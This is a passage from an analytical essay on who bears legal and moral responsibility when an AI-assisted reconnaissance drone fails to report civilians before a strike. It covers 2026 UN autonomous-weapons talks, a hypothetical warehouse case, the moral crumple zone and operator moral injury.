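International rules could eventually fill some of these gaps. The UN talks mentioned earlier take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. Their group of experts adopted its final report in early September 2026, according to a UN (2026) transcript. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate for treaty negotiations at the convention's review conference in November. Campaigners counted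 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference defended this as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, shows what such an instrument might contain. Under it, states *must* ensure individual accountability and effective internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations, but only *should* provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training. If this wording is kept, states will have a firmer duty to investigate an operator's mistake than to provide an interface that makes the mistake less likely. States also disagree about how much the wording changes the law.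 Turkey put on record, in another UN transcript, that the references to human judgement and control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

None of this would cover the drone team directly, because the draft concerns only autonomous weapons. Software that helps people choose targets is the subject of a separate, newer discussion, and states and others met informally in Geneva in June 2026 to discuss it. Human Rights Watch, in its briefing for that meeting, called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until safeguards exist. Under such a moratorium, headquarters could not base a strike on the drone's labels, however good the agreement behind them.

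### The family in the warehouse

For now, existing law has to determine who is responsible when a fact does not arrive. In the earlier warehouse example, the family goes in at 05:40, and the drone's software puts the chance that they are civilians at 70 per cent, well above the threshold for a report. But a fault in last week's software update stops the drone from sending the message. At 08:30 the team leader tells headquarters that armed men are using the warehouse and that the drone has reported no civilians. The commander orders a strike for 09:00, and it kills the family.

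Whether the state broke its obligations, whether anyone committed a crime and whether anyone deserves blame are separate questions that can have different answers.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and a court can hold it responsible without first finding a soldier guilty. The court must still find a violation, and a strike that kills civilians is not automatically one. The dispute would be about precautions. The state could argue that it had tested the drone and that nobody could have known about the fault. The family's lawyers could reply that the force had filmed the family for more than three hours, and that rerunning a few test cases after the update would have exposed the fault. The lawyers' argument seems stronger. The state also cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the drone, because its own people chose the drone and decided to rely on it. As the GGE on LAWS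 put it in the draft, responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

The commander has probably committed no war crime. The crime of attacking civilians requires intent to direct the attack at them, and he meant to hit armed men. The statute of the International Criminal Court also makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm, but he did not know, and that provision covers only international conflicts. Commanders can be held responsible for crimes by their subordinates that they should have known about, but a software fault is not a crime. He may, however, have neglected his duty to verify the target. He could have asked when somebody last watched the door, and whether "no civilians reported" meant that anyone had looked.

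In 2015, US forces bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Madison and colleagues attribute the strike to inadequate intelligence, poor communication and a failure to positively identify the target. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

The team leader's position depends on the exact wording. It was true that "the drone has reported no civilians", but saying "there are no civilians" would have treated a missing message as proof that the building held none, and the mistake would then have been a person's as well as the machine's.

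The operator did not decide on the attack and did not know the family was there, so criminal liability is very unlikely. She may still deserve some blame if she had time to look through the video and didn't. If the force had told her she could rely on the drone to report civilians, she deserves much less.

The developer may owe the army money under its contract, but a war crime would be very hard to prove against an engineer who skipped a test. The fault may also not be the developer's. Müller and colleagues distinguish developers, who create an AI system, from integrators, who fit it into an organisation and its other equipment, and users. They write about decisions to go to war, but the distinction applies here too. Their example of missing integration is the Signal group chat in which senior US officials discussed an impending operation in Yemen, and which included a journalist. An official's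 phone had stored the wrong number under a contact's name, so the information went to the wrong person even though the encryption worked. If the drone and the tablet each worked properly on their own but the update made their message formats incompatible, the person to ask would be whoever connected them. An agreement that names only the drone, the operator and the team leader omits that person.

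### Two changes to the case

The same deaths could occur because the operator missed a report that reached the tablet, or because the report could never have reached it, since nobody had written a clause about civilians. Investigators would ask different questions in each case.

| Who | The operator missed the report | Nobody wrote the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Did she have a realistic chance to read it? | Did she see the family on the video anyway? |
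| Team leader | Did the team leader know that she was skipping alerts? | Did the team leader notice the gap before the mission? |
| Commander | Did he ask what the drone had reported? | Did he know that having no report told him nothing? |
| Developer and integrators | Why was the report so easy to miss? | Had they explained what the drone could detect? |
| State | Why did a fact on a soldier's screen not reach the commander? | Why did it not ask for a fact it could have had? |

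The missed report makes the state's position worse, because the information had reached one of its soldiers. It probably does not make the commander a criminal, since he still did not know. That would change if the operator had passed the report on and the commander had ordered the strike anyway. He would have had to weigh the family's deaths against the value of the target, and a prosecutor could at least ask whether he had knowingly attacked civilians.

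Where the clause is missing, everyone can truthfully say they kept the agreement, but this is a weak defence. Human Rights Watch argues that an armed force which chooses a faster method of attack cannot use the resulting time pressure to excuse skipping precautions. The same reasoning should apply to ignorance, because a force that had a drone over the warehouse and never instructed it to report civilians caused its own ignorance. The blame shifts from the two soldiers towards whoever drafted and approved the agreement, possibly months earlier and in another country.

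### Sharing out responsibility

In the original case, a family is dead and quite possibly no individual has committed a crime. Some philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, denies that there is a moral gap, even if there is a legal one. Miller distinguishes causal, moral and institutional responsibility. Volcanoes and robots can be causally responsible for harm, but unlike human beings, they cannot be morally responsible. People also have institutional responsibility because of their roles. Only people can therefore be to blame for the deaths that the drone helped to cause.

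In Miller's example, a soldier reports a man apparently burying a bomb. A drone crew films the man from several angles, analysts correctly conclude that he is a terrorist, the crew's commander gives the order, and the operator fires. Miller treats the killing as a joint action for which the soldier, analysts, commander and operator are jointly responsible. The people in the warehouse case also acted together, but what they believed was false.

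Miller denies the gap on the grounds that people who knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable and deployed it anyway are responsible for the results. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. This argument works well for the faulty update, because engineers should know that updates can break things, but less well for a fault that no reasonable test would have found. In a later article, Miller (2025) responds to this problem by appealing to the precautionary principle, arguing that leaders who deploy a technology they do not understand, and ignore the risks, are responsible for the bad outcomes. Placing responsibility on the decision to deploy seems right, but by that standard it may also be wrong to deploy a great deal of ordinary military equipment.

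A bigger weakness is that joint responsibility does not settle how much each person bears. An operator who had five seconds to act should not bear the same share as a ministry that had five years. Miller's account of control suggests a way to divide responsibility. The people in control need to understand the technology and be competent to use it, and those who design their roles and equipment have to make responsible judgement possible. The less understanding, competence or opportunity for judgement an operator had, the more responsibility should move to the people who failed to provide them.

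Miller also points out that institutions can use standard operating procedures to attach duties to roles, and that this can create moral responsibilities nobody had before. A force can then discipline people who fail in these duties and, in some cases, impose civil costs or criminal sanctions. If that is right, a working agreement can create responsibilities as well as record them. For example, the operator in the invented agreement had only a general duty to be careful with civilians' lives until clause 7 required her to pass on each report within 30 seconds.

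The timing of these assignments therefore matters. Ariel Conn and Ingvild Bode argued in 2025 for assigning responsibility early in a system's development, and the warehouse case supports their argument. By the time two soldiers receive a drone, other people have decided what its software recognises, how the tablet displays a report and who reruns the tests after an update. A named engineer who had signed for rerunning those tests would have had a strong reason to do it. If the force assigns responsibility only after the strike, it will tend to assign it to the soldier who was holding the tablet.

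### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where a human operator takes the blame for the failure of a complex system they had little control over. This protects the system's reputation and the people who designed it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled a valve to close. The operators thought the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. They received much of the blame. A drone team faces the same problem if its tablet shows "report sent" and the operator's duties begin then, whether or not she has seen the report.

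A working agreement can protect the operator from this. In the original warehouse case, the agreement requires the drone to report and the log contains no report, so she can prove that the failure happened before anything reached her. Without an agreement, an investigator might have decided that a competent operator would have spotted the family herself.

If the report did appear on her screen, the same document works against her. The detector in the earlier example produced about 59 alerts an hour, of which 15 per cent were right. Suppose clause 7 requires her to pass on every one of them, and that she is extremely reliable and misses only one in a hundred. Over an eight-hour shift she receives 472 alerts. The chance that she misses none is

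0.99^472 ≈ 0.009

or less than 1 per cent. On almost every shift, then, a very good operator breaks the agreement, and the log records it. Most of the alerts she misses are shrubs and goats. But about 72 of the 472 are real civilians, and the chance that she misses at least one of those is 52 per cent. Nobody will care until a strike follows one of them. An investigator who then opens the log will find a signed duty, a time-stamped report and no action from the operator, while the decision to accept 50 false alerts an hour may appear nowhere.

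An agreement protects the operator only if it also records what other people owe her. It could limit the number of alerts she has to handle and state what happens above that limit, such as a second operator joining or the team telling headquarters that it can no longer check every report. It could name the person who accepted the false alert rate. It could also state which facts she may rely on the drone to report, so that nobody can later claim she should have watched for them herself. Before imposing a duty, drafters can test it by having several good operators try to fulfil it for a full shift. If none of them can, the clause will mostly leave operators to blame for breaches they could not avoid.

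### What the operator carries

An operator may still feel responsible after an investigation clears her. Alexander, a US Navy officer, argues that people who work alongside autonomous weapons that kill unlawfully may become morally "enmeshed" with the machine and feel responsible for what it does. The result could be *moral injury*, lasting damage to a person's conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. This argument contradicts two common expectations, that machines will spare soldiers the psychological burden of killing and that they will make soldiers indifferent to it.

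The argument draws partly on Bernard Williams's example of a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Others should not blame the driver, but most of us would find it strange if he felt no worse than a bystander. An operator who learns that her drone had filmed the family without alerting her is in much the same position. Alexander also points to bomb disposal teams who named their robots and mourned them when they were destroyed, which suggests that soldiers do not always see machines as mere equipment.

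Alexander calls the argument a theoretical exploration, and there is no direct evidence yet from operators of autonomous weapons. The nearest evidence comes from crews of remotely piloted aircraft. One study that Alexander cites found no significant difference in rates of mental health diagnoses between these crews and pilots who fly aboard their aircraft, so distance alone does not seem to protect people. But remote crews take part in the killing, while the drone team only supplies information and may never learn what happened to the people it labelled.

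Telling operators the outcome seems right, provided that they also hear the log's findings, including anything the machine failed to report, and have someone to talk to afterwards. Headquarters could continue to withhold the outcome, which would spare some operators a great deal of distress, but feedback may help them feel responsible for their labels. The US Air Force already places chaplains and mental health staff in its drone units, and Alexander suggests building on that practice. A reconnaissance team whose drone carries no weapons could easily be overlooked when this support is assigned.
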